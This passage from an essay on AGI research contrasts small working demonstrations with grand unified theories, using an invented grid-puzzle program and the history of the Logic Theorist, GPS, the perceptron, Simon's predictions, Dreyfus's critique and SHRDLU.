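# Working demonstrations and complete theories in the search for artificial general intelligence, and the record of claims that one idea explains intelligence

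## What a small working program can show and what a complete theory claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and perform well across the broad range of tasks that people can handle. A system that could keep a company's accounts, then pick up organic chemistry, then learn a card game from its rule sheet would be well on the way to AGI. Narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, a standard example, beat the world chess champion but could do little else.

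Researchers have tried to build general intelligence in machines since the 1950s, long before the name AGI caught on, and they have never agreed on where to start. Some start with a small program to show that a mechanism works, while others want a complete theory of intelligence before they write a program. People in both groups have claimed that one idea, such as search or prediction, explains all of intelligence.

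When somebody presents a new design for general intelligence and shows a program solving a few puzzles, what has the audience learned?

Latch is a program invented for this example. It solves puzzles on a six-by-six grid with four coloured blocks, whose positions it receives as a list of coordinates. Each puzzle gives a starting arrangement and a target arrangement, and Latch has to find a series of one-square moves from one to the other. It stores the move sequences that solved earlier puzzles, and for each new puzzle it picks out the relevant ones and splices them into a plan. At its launch, Latch solves nine puzzles out of ten, and its inventors declare that intelligence is splicing, the recombining of remembered fragments.

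An architecture is the fixed parts of an AI system and the way they connect. Latch's store and splicing routine are part of its architecture, but the sequences it collects are not. The launch was a feasibility test, a small program run on a limited task and meant to show that a proposed mechanism can work. The grid is a toy domain, a simplified task world without most real-world difficulties. For example, no block ever slips or is hidden behind another. The slogan about splicing is a grand unified theory, an account meant to explain all of general intelligence from one principle or a small set of connected principles.

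The announcement runs together three claims that need very different evidence:

- The task claim: splicing solves these grid puzzles.
- The breadth claim: splicing would solve many other kinds of task.
- The single-principle claim: splicing is enough to explain or produce general intelligence.

### Did the mechanism solve the task?

Solving nine puzzles out of ten is weak evidence even for the task claim, because the inventors may have spent months adjusting Latch to solve those particular puzzles. A held-out test avoids this by using problems that neither the system nor its designers have seen. The ARC-AGI puzzle competition, for instance, scores entries on a private set of problems. For Latch, an outsider could generate 200 new puzzles.

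Suppose Latch solves 190 of the 200 puzzles. That would show that the program works, but not whether splicing helps. Testing that requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Here, the inventors could empty the store and let the program try moves blindly. Four different blocks can be arranged on 36 squares in 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 = 1,413,720 ways, and a laptop can run through all of them quickly. The blind version would probably solve all 200 puzzles, which would show that the advertised mechanism adds nothing to the program's performance.

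In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) reported both kinds of comparison for the Logic Theorist, their program for finding proofs in symbolic logic. They estimated that their main exhaustive method would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in a few minutes. They also ran what would now be called an ablation, which showed that the program relied heavily on stored results. With its earlier results in memory, the Logic Theorist had proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. When they deleted those results, it failed to prove the theorem. When they restored a single earlier theorem, it succeeded in fifteen minutes, with a proof of three steps instead of one.

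On this basis they could claim sufficiency, meaning that a mechanism can produce a stated behaviour by itself, whether or not people produce it that way. The Logic Theorist's methods were sufficient for proving a good number of logic theorems. But the three were offering the program as a theory of how people solve problems, and they knew the standard objection that two systems can do the same job by different processes. They answered that a fully specified mechanism that produces the behaviour is still strong evidence, particularly against theories that cannot specify one. They relied on the fact that nobody had specified any other program for the job, apart from exhaustive search, which was far too slow. Latch's inventors can't make that argument, because exhaustive search works fine on their grid.

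### Would it solve many tasks?

The small grid also doesn't show what happens as problems grow. Ten blocks on a twelve-by-twelve grid can be arranged in about 3 × 10²¹ ways, and a machine checking a billion of them per second would need nearly 90,000 years to check them all. Blind search, which looked perfect at the launch, is useless here. Splicing might do much better, or the store might fill up with fragments that never quite fit. The launch doesn't show which would happen, so a larger grid would be a more informative test than another hundred small puzzles.

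Success on a larger grid would still only show that Latch works on grids. Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide he last updated in February 2026, warns that when people say an AGI system has some capability, they have often demonstrated only one instance of it. "Latch can plan" may just mean that Latch can plan block moves. To support the claim of breadth, the inventors would have to run the same architecture on tasks that other people chose, such as timetables or word problems, and report how much they rewrote between tasks. If every new task takes them a month of reprogramming, the generality comes from their work rather than from Latch.

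*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted broad abilities, including general knowledge, working memory and auditory processing, based on a theory that psychologists use to organise tests of human ability. Latch has some claim to planning, which is one of five narrower abilities under on-the-spot reasoning, itself one of the ten. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) adds that generality requires reliability as tasks vary, as well as breadth of performance.

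A child who solves nine of the puzzles will almost certainly solve a tenth with red and blue swapped. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, says that modern AI systems are often sensitive to changes as harmless as that, and argues that testers have carried over assumptions about behaviour from testing people. On this view, a score supports a claim about a capability only together with explicit assumptions about how the capability works. The claim that Latch can plan because it solved 190 grid puzzles leaves those assumptions out.

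There is also no agreed meaning of "general" to test against. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way, and so rejects the well-educated adult as a yardstick. Wang quotes a 2007 interpretation under which an AGI needs only the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". By that standard, a test should measure whether Latch improves with practice, and its first-day score on timetables hardly matters.

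The choice of definition can change whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper checked this claim against five families of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim met the performance-based definition but failed under three others, including the one that covers the ten-ability test. Under an economic definition, the question stayed open for lack of evidence about the replacement of human labour. Latch's inventors should therefore say which definition they mean before testing starts, or they will be free to pick whichever one their results satisfy.

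### Is it the whole of intelligence?

No number of solved puzzles can establish the claim that splicing alone explains intelligence. Its defenders need to define intelligence in advance and argue, for each ability the definition includes, that splicing produces it. Then they need to remove every other mechanism and show that the abilities remain. If even one ability depends on another mechanism, the claim is false.

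Latch already has this problem. It "picks out the relevant sequences" using a scoring rule that its inventors wrote to compare the positions of blocks. That rule isn't splicing, and it contains a fair amount of the inventors' own knowledge about grids, so splicing alone doesn't explain even the launch.

That defect in Latch does not prove that one principle could never be enough. Wang defends a principle-based approach against the standard worry that intelligence has too many aspects for a single theory to explain and reproduce. In *From NARS to a Thinking Machine*, he replies that earlier single-technique projects may have failed because they chose the wrong aim or technique, and that even a simple technique can produce very complicated behaviour in a complicated environment. He adds that when a unified system fails, its builders at least learn the limits of the technique, whereas in a system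 assembled from many techniques it is hard to tell what went wrong.

### Why start with a program, and why start with a theory

The best reason to write the program early is that gaps in an idea are easy to miss in prose. In *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, Guest and Martin give the example of an offer of two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza. The offer gives the buyer less pizza, because the two small ones total 226 square inches and the large one is 254. This surprises even people who know the formula for the area of a circle, because they were counting pizzas in their heads. They would have said they were using one model when they were actually using another, and doing the calculation reveals the difference.

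Writing the code exposed a subtler problem with Guest and Martin's first formula, which multiplied the number of pizzas in an order by the area of one pizza. The formula gives the right answer to the original question, but it assumes that all the pizzas in an order are the same size. When they programmed it, they changed it to add up the areas one by one, so that it could also handle an 11-inch pizza with a 13-inch one. Latch's inventors would have had a similar experience with the word "relevant", which makes sense in a sentence but needs a precise definition before anyone can write a function for it.

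One argument for having a theory is that it saves time, since anyone can write thousands of small programs and most of them lead nowhere. *The Goal of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of Wang's 2006 book, compares AI researchers to climbers below a cloud-covered peak with several paths and no map. The climbers can't be certain which path is shortest until they have fully explored every one, so if they wait for certainty they will never leave. But it is also foolish to choose a path at random when they know something about mountains, and a theory of intelligence gives researchers that kind of knowledge.

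Theory also supplies what the breadth claim lacks, a reason why success on one task should carry over to another. Communications of the ACM's *Do We Need A Theory of AI?* points out that engineers designing a wing can rely on well-tested laws of physics, and asks what the equivalent is for AI researchers. Aerodynamics justifies drawing conclusions about a full-size wing from a small model. Without a comparable theory, researchers have no such justification for inferring success on timetables from success on grid puzzles.

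A theory helps only if a builder can act on it, and many can't be used this way. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book built around Wang's own theory, says that many theories give researchers no guidance on what to build, or assume idealised conditions that no real system meets. Formal theorists and program builders argued for decades over which side had the worse problem, and Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky later had a similar argument within the AGI field.

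### Theory and program as stages of one project

Wang's description of the work makes the two preferences seem less opposed. An AGI project, Wang writes, typically consists of a theory of intelligence in a human language, a model of that theory in symbols or mathematics, and a computer implementation of the model. His doctoral thesis, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (Wang, 1995), takes them in that order. The model has to remove every ambiguity in the theory, and the program has to run on an available machine. Wang then reconsiders the theory in light of the program.

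His system NARS, short for the thesis title, shows what each stage adds. The theory defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, but it leaves open how much a single observation should count. The model specifies this with two numbers for each of the system's beliefs. Frequency is the favourable evidence divided by the total evidence, and confidence is w / (w + 1), where w is the total amount of evidence. A single observation gives a confidence of 0.5. Three favourable observations out of four give a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. Three hundred out of four hundred give the same frequency, with a confidence of about 0.998.

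The verbal theory doesn't specify the 1 in that formula. Replacing it with a 2 produces a different model of the same theory, in which a single observation gives a confidence of only 0.33. *The Goal of Artificial Intelligence* states that one theory allows several models, each of which allows several programs.

The program then raises questions that the formulas don't answer. Real memory fills up, so NARS gives every item a priority and discards the items with the lowest, and one question is how to choose the settings that control this. *NARS in the Future*, the last chapter of the 2006 book, proposes tuning them by hand on a set of benchmark cases, and predicts that each setting will have a normal range but no single best value. The same chapter says that higher levels guide the lower ones, lower levels expose problems for the higher ones to solve, and none of the three stages can be finished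 alone.

A project can also start with a working program rather than a theory. Newell and colleagues say they built the Logic Theorist to prove theorems, without fitting it to data about people, but they still presented it as a theory of human problem solving.

Because the stages are separate, it is hard to tell which one explains the success or failure of a launch like Latch's. If the program fails, the fault may lie in a bug, in the formal model or in the idea of splicing. Guest and Martin consider it premature to generalise from one implementation's success or failure when nobody can recreate it from the written specification. It would therefore be useful to ask Latch's inventors for the specification alone, without the code. A second team could then build its own version and run it on the 200 held-out puzzles. If that version fails while the original keeps working, the original's success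 depends on something the inventors never wrote down.

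## The first programs offered as general theories, 1955 to 1969

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, one of the first working AI programs, and presented it as an account of how people solve problems. Newell and Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. From the autumn of 1955, Newell used computer simulation as his main tool for understanding the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024). The three followed the Logic Theorist with a program meant to handle many kinds of problem. Meanwhile, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was building a machine that learned to sort patterns from examples.

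### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

The problems given to the program came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. Chapter 2 proves simple theorems from a few axioms. Each line of a proof must be an axiom, an earlier theorem or something that follows from earlier lines. The rules of logic determine which steps are legal, but a legal step can be useless, and there are far too many legal sequences to try them all.

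The Logic Theorist worked backward from the statement it had to prove, trying four methods in a fixed order. Substitution looked for a stored theorem that became the goal when other expressions replaced its variables. Detachment looked for a stored theorem of the form "A implies the goal", which left A as a new problem. The other two methods were forms of chaining. To prove "a implies c", the program could take a known "a implies b" and try to prove "b implies c", or take a known "b implies c" and try to prove "a implies b". It put each new problem on a list and applied the same four methods to it.

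Newell and colleagues trace the search for a proof of "p implies p". Substitution fails because the program has no similar enough theorem in memory. Detachment finds a theorem that the program can rewrite as "p implies (p implies p)", so proving p would be enough. But p could be any sentence, true or false, so the program can't prove it. Chaining then finds the stored theorem "p implies (p or p)". The remaining step, "(p or p) implies p", is an axiom, which completes the proof.

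To limit its search, the program described each expression by its number of levels, distinct variables and argument places before trying a substitution. It then tried only theorems whose description matched the goal's, about one in ten. Computing the descriptions for the axioms took about twenty seconds at the start and saved roughly a third of the computing time later.

The inventors gave the program the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 in order and let it store each one it proved. It proved 38 of them, or 73%, on a computer that performed about 15,000 operations a second. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45. The time rose sharply with each extra step in a proof, so harder theorems were likely to take much longer.

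### The argument that a program is a theory

In their 1958 paper, Newell and colleagues describe a problem solver as a set of memories that hold symbols, a list of elementary operations on those symbols, and rules for combining the operations into programs. Each operation must be definite enough for some known physical mechanism to carry out. Anyone given the program can work out what behaviour follows. The computer is only a convenience for this, and Newell and colleagues say that people could have written such programs if computers had never existed. In a letter that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, Simon held that programs simulating human thought have as good a claim to be theories as the differential equations of physics.

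The sufficiency argument addresses how simple processes could add up to the solution of a hard problem, which psychologists had found mysterious. The Logic Theorist solves such problems using only simple, fully specified processes, so simple processes are enough when suitably organised. The paper concludes that "nothing more need be added to the constitution of a successful problem solver".

That conclusion is sound for proofs in elementary logic, but it doesn't show that people find proofs in the same way. The three men offered separate evidence for that. Like people, the program was affected by the order of the problems and benefited from hints. Earlier theorems could also slow it down. It needed about 45 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 with all of them in memory, because it explored so many dead ends, but only about 15 with the axioms and one earlier theorem. Psychologists knew of similar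 effects in people, but the comparison was purely qualitative, and the three men wrote that a more exact test had to wait for new experiments.

The argument also relied on the absence of rivals, but one soon appeared. The logician Hao Wang (not the Pei Wang who built NARS) wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided the Logic Theorist. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, called the program the greatest achievement in mechanical theorem-proving. The exhaustive search that Newell and colleagues had used for comparison was a poor method for this task. Even a truth table, which checks every combination of true and false, needs only two rows to confirm "p implies p" and 2ᵏ rows for a statement with k variables, although it doesn't produce a proof in the style of *Principia*.

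Wang's program showed that a second mechanism could prove the same theorems, so proving them was no longer a reason to favour either mechanism as a theory of human thought. Only comparing the programs with people could provide such a reason, and that comparison was the weaker part of the evidence.

Newell and colleagues stated that a single program covers only one kind of problem solver "in a particular class of situations". They expected the programs a person uses for logic and for chess to be similar. In their next project, they tried to build the part that such programs share.

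### How the General Problem Solver worked

The three men first developed the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. The AI researcher Drew McDermott later objected to the name. GPS describes a problem as a starting state, a goal state and a set of operators that change one state into another. Using a method called means-ends analysis, it compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks in a table for operators that tend to reduce it. *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a short teaching page from the University of Texas at Austin, describes the hope that using these differences to guide the search would make it more efficient than blind trial.

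GPS has three types of goal, and working on one can create subgoals of another type. A transform goal is to turn one state into another, a reduce goal is to remove a particular difference, and an apply goal is to apply an operator to a state. If GPS can't apply the operator yet, it treats whatever prevents this as a new difference to reduce.

One of the two tasks in the 1963 version was the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. Three of each must cross a river from left to right in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. Write each state as the number of missionaries on the left bank, the number of cannibals there, and the position of the boat. A simplified trace begins like this:

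1. Transform (3, 3, left) into (0, 0, right). The comparison finds six people too many on the left.
2. Reduce that difference. The table lists boat trips from left to right.
3. Apply the trip in which two cannibals cross. It is legal and gives (3, 1, right).
4. Transform (3, 1, right) into (0, 0, right). There are still four people too many on the left, so the table calls for another trip from left to right.
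5. Apply such a trip. It can't start, because the boat is on the right, so the boat's position becomes a difference to reduce.
6. The table lists return trips for that difference. One cannibal rows back, which gives (3, 2, left), and the trip in step 5 can go ahead.

GPS was attractive because its general procedure produced the subgoal of bringing the boat back before the second crossing, without anyone having written an instruction to do so.

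The same puzzle exposes a weakness. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings, and the fifth leaves one missionary and one cannibal on the left. The only legal move then, other than undoing the last one, is for a missionary and a cannibal to row back together, which puts four people on the left instead of two. This move looks like a mistake if progress is measured by the number of people still to cross, so whoever sets up the task has to choose differences that don't rule it out.

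### How general GPS was

*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) lists what people had to write for each task. The core of the program, which dealt only with objects and operators in the abstract, took up 4,700 words of memory. Symbolic logic needed another 2,100 words of routines and data, about 45% of the core's size, and the river puzzle needed 900. The material for logic included the operators, the table connecting them with differences, and routines for comparing two expressions and judging their similarity. The river puzzle also needed a special routine to carry out the boat trips, because they didn't fit the format that GPS used for rules of logic.

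Each step of the reasoning in the trace therefore depended on human choices. GPS could look up the right operator for "boat on the wrong bank" only because a person had decided that this difference mattered and specified how to handle it. Latch's inventors had similarly put their knowledge of grids into a scoring rule.

Memory was another limit. Each goal took up 100 to 150 words, and the machine had about 16,000 words of working space, so its fast memory could have held at most about 160 goals, even with nothing else in it.

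The fullest test of the program's generality appeared in *GPS* (1969), a book by George Ernst and Newell that grew out of a 1966 thesis at Carnegie. Ernst and Newell gave a revised GPS eleven tasks, including the missionaries and cannibals, the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, proofs in a richer logic, parsing sentences, measuring water with jugs and continuing a series of letters. A person again had to specify the objects, operators and differences for each task, and rank the differences by difficulty. Another of the tasks, the bridges of Königsberg, asks for a walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once. The mathematician Leonhard Euler had proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists. GPS could fail to find one, but it had no means of proving the task impossible.

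GPS handled eleven tasks with one core program. That is evidence of breadth, and far more than most projects have offered, but the tasks were small. *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978), by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, points out that the river puzzle has only 32 states once someone represents it with three numbers. Even the simplest search program solves it quickly, so GPS's solution is weak evidence for the value of means-ends analysis.

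McCarthy's three numbers are a large part of the solution. Saul Amarel reformulated the same puzzle five times, and each change made it easier to solve. GPS worked within the formulation it was given, so people had already done this part of the work before the program started.

### What the perceptron learned, and how

In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958), who worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, asks how a brain stores information and how the stored information affects recognition and behaviour. His perceptron was an early neural network in which light sensors feed a layer of intermediate units through fixed wiring. Each intermediate unit feeds an output through a connection with an adjustable strength, or weight, and the network learns by changing these weights.

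With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the output is 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and b is an adjustable constant. After each example, the rule changes nothing if the output was right. If the output was 0 and should have been 1, the rule adds each input to its weight and adds 1 to b. If the output was 1 and should have been 0, it subtracts the same amounts.

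Suppose the machine has to learn "or", which means it should output 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). All three numbers start at zero, and a trainer repeatedly shows the machine the examples in that order.

| Pass | Example with a wrong output | w₁ | w₂ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) gives 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 0) gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
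| 3 | (0, 0) gives 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the fourth pass every output is right, so learning stops after four corrections.

In general, if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. Albert Novikoff published a tightened proof in 1962, according to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron*. The modern form of the theorem limits the number of corrections to (R/γ)², where R is the length of the longest input (counting b as an input that is always 1) and γ measures how cleanly the best setting separates the two classes. For "or", R² is 3 and γ is 1/3, so the limit is 27.

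### What Rosenblatt and the newspapers claimed

The US Navy paid for the work, and its research office held a press conference in Washington on 7 July 1958. Rosenblatt demonstrated a perceptron simulated on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer. The New York Times reported the next day that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". Mitchell (2021) quotes these words in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* as an early example of overconfidence. On 13 July the Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*.

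Rosenblatt (1958), writing in his laboratory's own magazine that summer, introduced a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". He also promised that it would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", although the rule above requires a trainer who knows the right answer to every example. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes to Rosenblatt himself the claim that self-reproducing, conscious brains would be possible to build. Reporters turned that possibility into an expectation, but the idea seems to have come from him. His journal paper is much more careful.

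The purpose-built machine, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors. It told squares from circles with 99.8% accuracy and squares from diamonds with 100%, and it learned to separate the letters X and E perfectly from 20 examples, according to *The machine that learned too early* (2026). These were good results for hardware that learned its own weights, but each task was a choice between two shapes, which is far from talking or consciousness.

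### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. People often say that the book ended work on neural networks by showing that they can't compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise, can't compute it. The output for (0, 0) must be 0, so b can't be above zero. The outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) must be 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be above zero, and so must their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. But the output for (1, 1) must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b can't be above zero. Since b isn't positive, w₁ + w₂ + 2b can't be above zero either, which is a contradiction.

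Rosenblatt's machine could avoid this limitation with an intermediate unit connected to both inputs. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many sensors a single intermediate unit must be connected to for a given task, when only the weights between the intermediate units and the output can be adjusted.

To compute parity, which means deciding whether the number of lit sensors is odd, a perceptron needs at least one unit that looks at every sensor. Suppose a perceptron with n sensors gets parity right and none of its units looks at more than k sensors. Parity depends only on how many sensors are lit, so averaging the perceptron's score over every possible rearrangement of the sensors leaves it on the correct side of zero. The averaged score is a polynomial in the number of lit sensors, with degree at most k. As that number goes from 0 to n, the score has to switch sides n times, which requires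 a degree of at least n. So k must be at least n. On the Mark I, at least one unit would have needed wires to all 400 sensors.

They also studied connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece. To detect it, some unit must take input from a number of sensors that grows without limit as the image gets larger. Their argument for units that each take input from only a small patch uses a long figure whose left and right ends can each be drawn in two ways. The figure is in one piece only when exactly one end has been changed. No unit takes input from both ends, so the changes contribute separately to the score, like the two inputs of "exclusive or", and the same contradiction follows.

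These theorems hold for any training method, but only for networks with a single layer of adjustable weights and limits on the inputs to each intermediate unit. A network with a second adjustable layer can easily compute "exclusive or" by having one unit compute "or", another compute "and", and the output unit subtract the second result from the first.

Such a network still lacked a training method. The perceptron rule relies on knowing the correct output, and nobody supplies that for a unit in the middle. Rosenblatt's group was already working on deeper machines. Rosenblatt (1963), a collection of the group's research, opens with a paper by Harry Kesten on whether learning settles down in a four-layer perceptron. Minsky and Papert guessed that the extension to many layers would prove sterile, but said that this judgement needed investigation. The later success of multi-layer networks showed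 that the guess was wrong, though the theorems still stand. Mitchell's summary, that the book showed perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem, is fair for the machines the book analysed.

### The predictions of 1957 and how they turned out

On 14 November 1957, Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) credits the content to both men, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the speech. Simon told the audience that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He warned that successful examples were still very few. They included the Logic Theorist, a program that learned to tell the letter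 A from O, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music.

He then made four predictions for the ten years ending in November 1967. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated the predictions about mathematics and music, and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs.

The first prediction was that a computer would be "the world's chess champion". In October 1960 their own chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner, Dreyfus reports. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in May 1997, almost thirty years after the deadline. In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, Simon and Toshinori Munakata credit most of Deep Blue's improvement since its defeat the year before to better chess knowledge rather than faster search.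 Its speed had only doubled, and with four or five moves to consider at each turn, doubling the speed adds only about half a move of depth. That is a reasonable account of the last year of work, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue played as people do, and they say Deep Blue wasn't meant to.

The second prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, although few people outside the field would call it important. The prediction has certainly come true by now. In May 2026, more than 58 years after the deadline, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, 2026).

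The third prediction, that critics would accept computer music as having "considerable aesthetic value", has no clear date of fulfillment because nobody specified which critics or how many. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for real Bach, but fooling an audience is different from gaining critics' acceptance. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) counts only the chess prediction as fulfilled and says that hardly anybody listens to computer music.

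The last prediction was that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. This had not happened by 1967 and still hasn't. If it had, Guest and Martin would not need to advise psychologists to write their theories as code. One could argue that the part about qualitative statements came true, since many psychologists did come to describe the mind as a processor of information.

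The mathematician Richard Bellman replied almost at once. His letter, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, proposes a rule for forecasters called the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." When the philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon for a reference, in an exchange headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

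Simon deserves credit for foreseeing the kinds of things computers would do, when many people thought them impossible. But his ten-year deadline also implied that existing methods were close to the goal, and he was badly wrong about that. Deep Blue ran on hardware thousands of times faster than anything available in 1957, and the mathematics of 2026 came from large neural networks, a line of work that didn't begin with the Logic Theorist. In 1960 Simon went further, predicting that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years.

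### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

RAND published the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the field even though Newell and Shaw had done much of their work there. Dreyfus described a recurring pattern of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty. For example, Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs were still playing badly nine years after the first one beat a weak player. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter said hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but in 1963 they weren't. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher in that field, explained that the early results had misled people because the programs had solved many problems, but these were the easy ones.

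Dreyfus also offered an explanation, which made much stronger claims than his history. Researchers assumed that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, so a program for simple cases could be extended to hard ones. He argued that people rely on abilities that step-by-step programs leave out. A chess player notices the part of the board that matters without going through the alternatives one by one. People pick out what is essential in a problem, and they understand an ambiguous sentence from its context without listing all its meanings. Dreyfus concluded that significant progress on activities that need these abilities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the human brain was the only existing model.

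Dreyfus was mostly right about the history but mostly wrong in his forecast. He wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost a game to one, Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack at MIT. His larger mistake was to extend his well-founded doubts about hand-written rules and guided search to everything a digital computer could ever do. By 2021 Mitchell could list speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation among the achievements of neural networks, which run on ordinary digital computers.

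Hubert Dreyfus later called the mistake behind the early optimism about AI the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that the first work on computer intelligence put the field on a continuous path to full AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

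Some first steps did lead to later successes. The weak chess programs of the 1950s searched through moves and scored the resulting positions, and Deep Blue did the same with far more speed and knowledge. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, describes this as the field's normal way of working, in which somebody writes a program that performs a task crudely and others gradually refine it. The perceptron is a stronger example, because today's neural networks also learn by adjusting weights to reduce errors.

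These cases support different conclusions, however. Chess programs led to a better chess program, which still couldn't do anything else. Neural networks led to systems with great breadth, but only after researchers had found out how to train many layers, and the Mark I's results on squares and circles did not show that they would. GPS had a stronger claim to generality than either in the 1960s, and a comparison of demonstrated breadth in 1965 would have favored it, but its method did not grow into a general intelligence. Newell went on to a different design, which became the basis of his later unified theory.

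Mitchell sees the same fallacy in claims about more recent systems. People hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its question-answering system Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and a headline described OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. She argues that each impressive result in a narrow area made the whole field look further along than it was, and that the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

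Five years later, GPT-3 is the only one of the three examples to have had general successors. Language models built along the same lines now write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models complete half of a set of mostly software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The headline about GPT-3 has proved more accurate than Mitchell's scepticism, at least about where that work was going. Her objection to the reasoning still holds, because people said the same about Deep Blue and Watson just as confidently.

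## Demonstration programs and their critics, 1970 to 1984

The programs of the 1960s mostly solved puzzles. Around 1970, researchers began showing programs that seemed closer to ordinary thinking, and outsiders found these much harder to judge. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT between 1968 and 1970, took orders in English and carried them out on a table of toy blocks. AM, the subject of Douglas Lenat's 1976 thesis at Stanford, started from simple ideas about sets and arrived at prime numbers. Both programs impressed experts, and both depended heavily on something the demonstrations didn't show.

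### How SHRDLU handled a sentence

SHRDLU's table, blocks and robot hand existed only as a picture on a screen and a list of facts in memory. A person typed sentences, and the program took 10 to 15 seconds on average to reply. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) prints a dialogue of 44 exchanges. When the person asked for a big red block, the program first moved a green block off it. When the person typed "grasp the pyramid", it replied that it didn't know which of the three pyramids to grasp. It accepted a definition of the new word "steeple" and then built one. When the person asked why it had dropped a block, which it had not done, it answered that it couldn't explain "a non-existent event".

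The program had three main parts, which dealt with grammar, the meanings of words, and planning. Earlier programs had usually finished with the grammar of a sentence before considering its meaning, but SHRDLU worked on both together. For example, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings, because the pyramid may already be on the block or may have to go there. SHRDLU chose between them as follows:

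1. The grammar routines first group "the blue pyramid on the block" as a description of one object.
2. The word "the" implies a particular object, so a meaning routine immediately searches the list of facts for a blue pyramid that is standing on a block.
3. It finds none. The grammar routines give up that grouping and try "the blue pyramid" instead.
4. That leaves "on the block in the box", which they read as the place where the pyramid should go.

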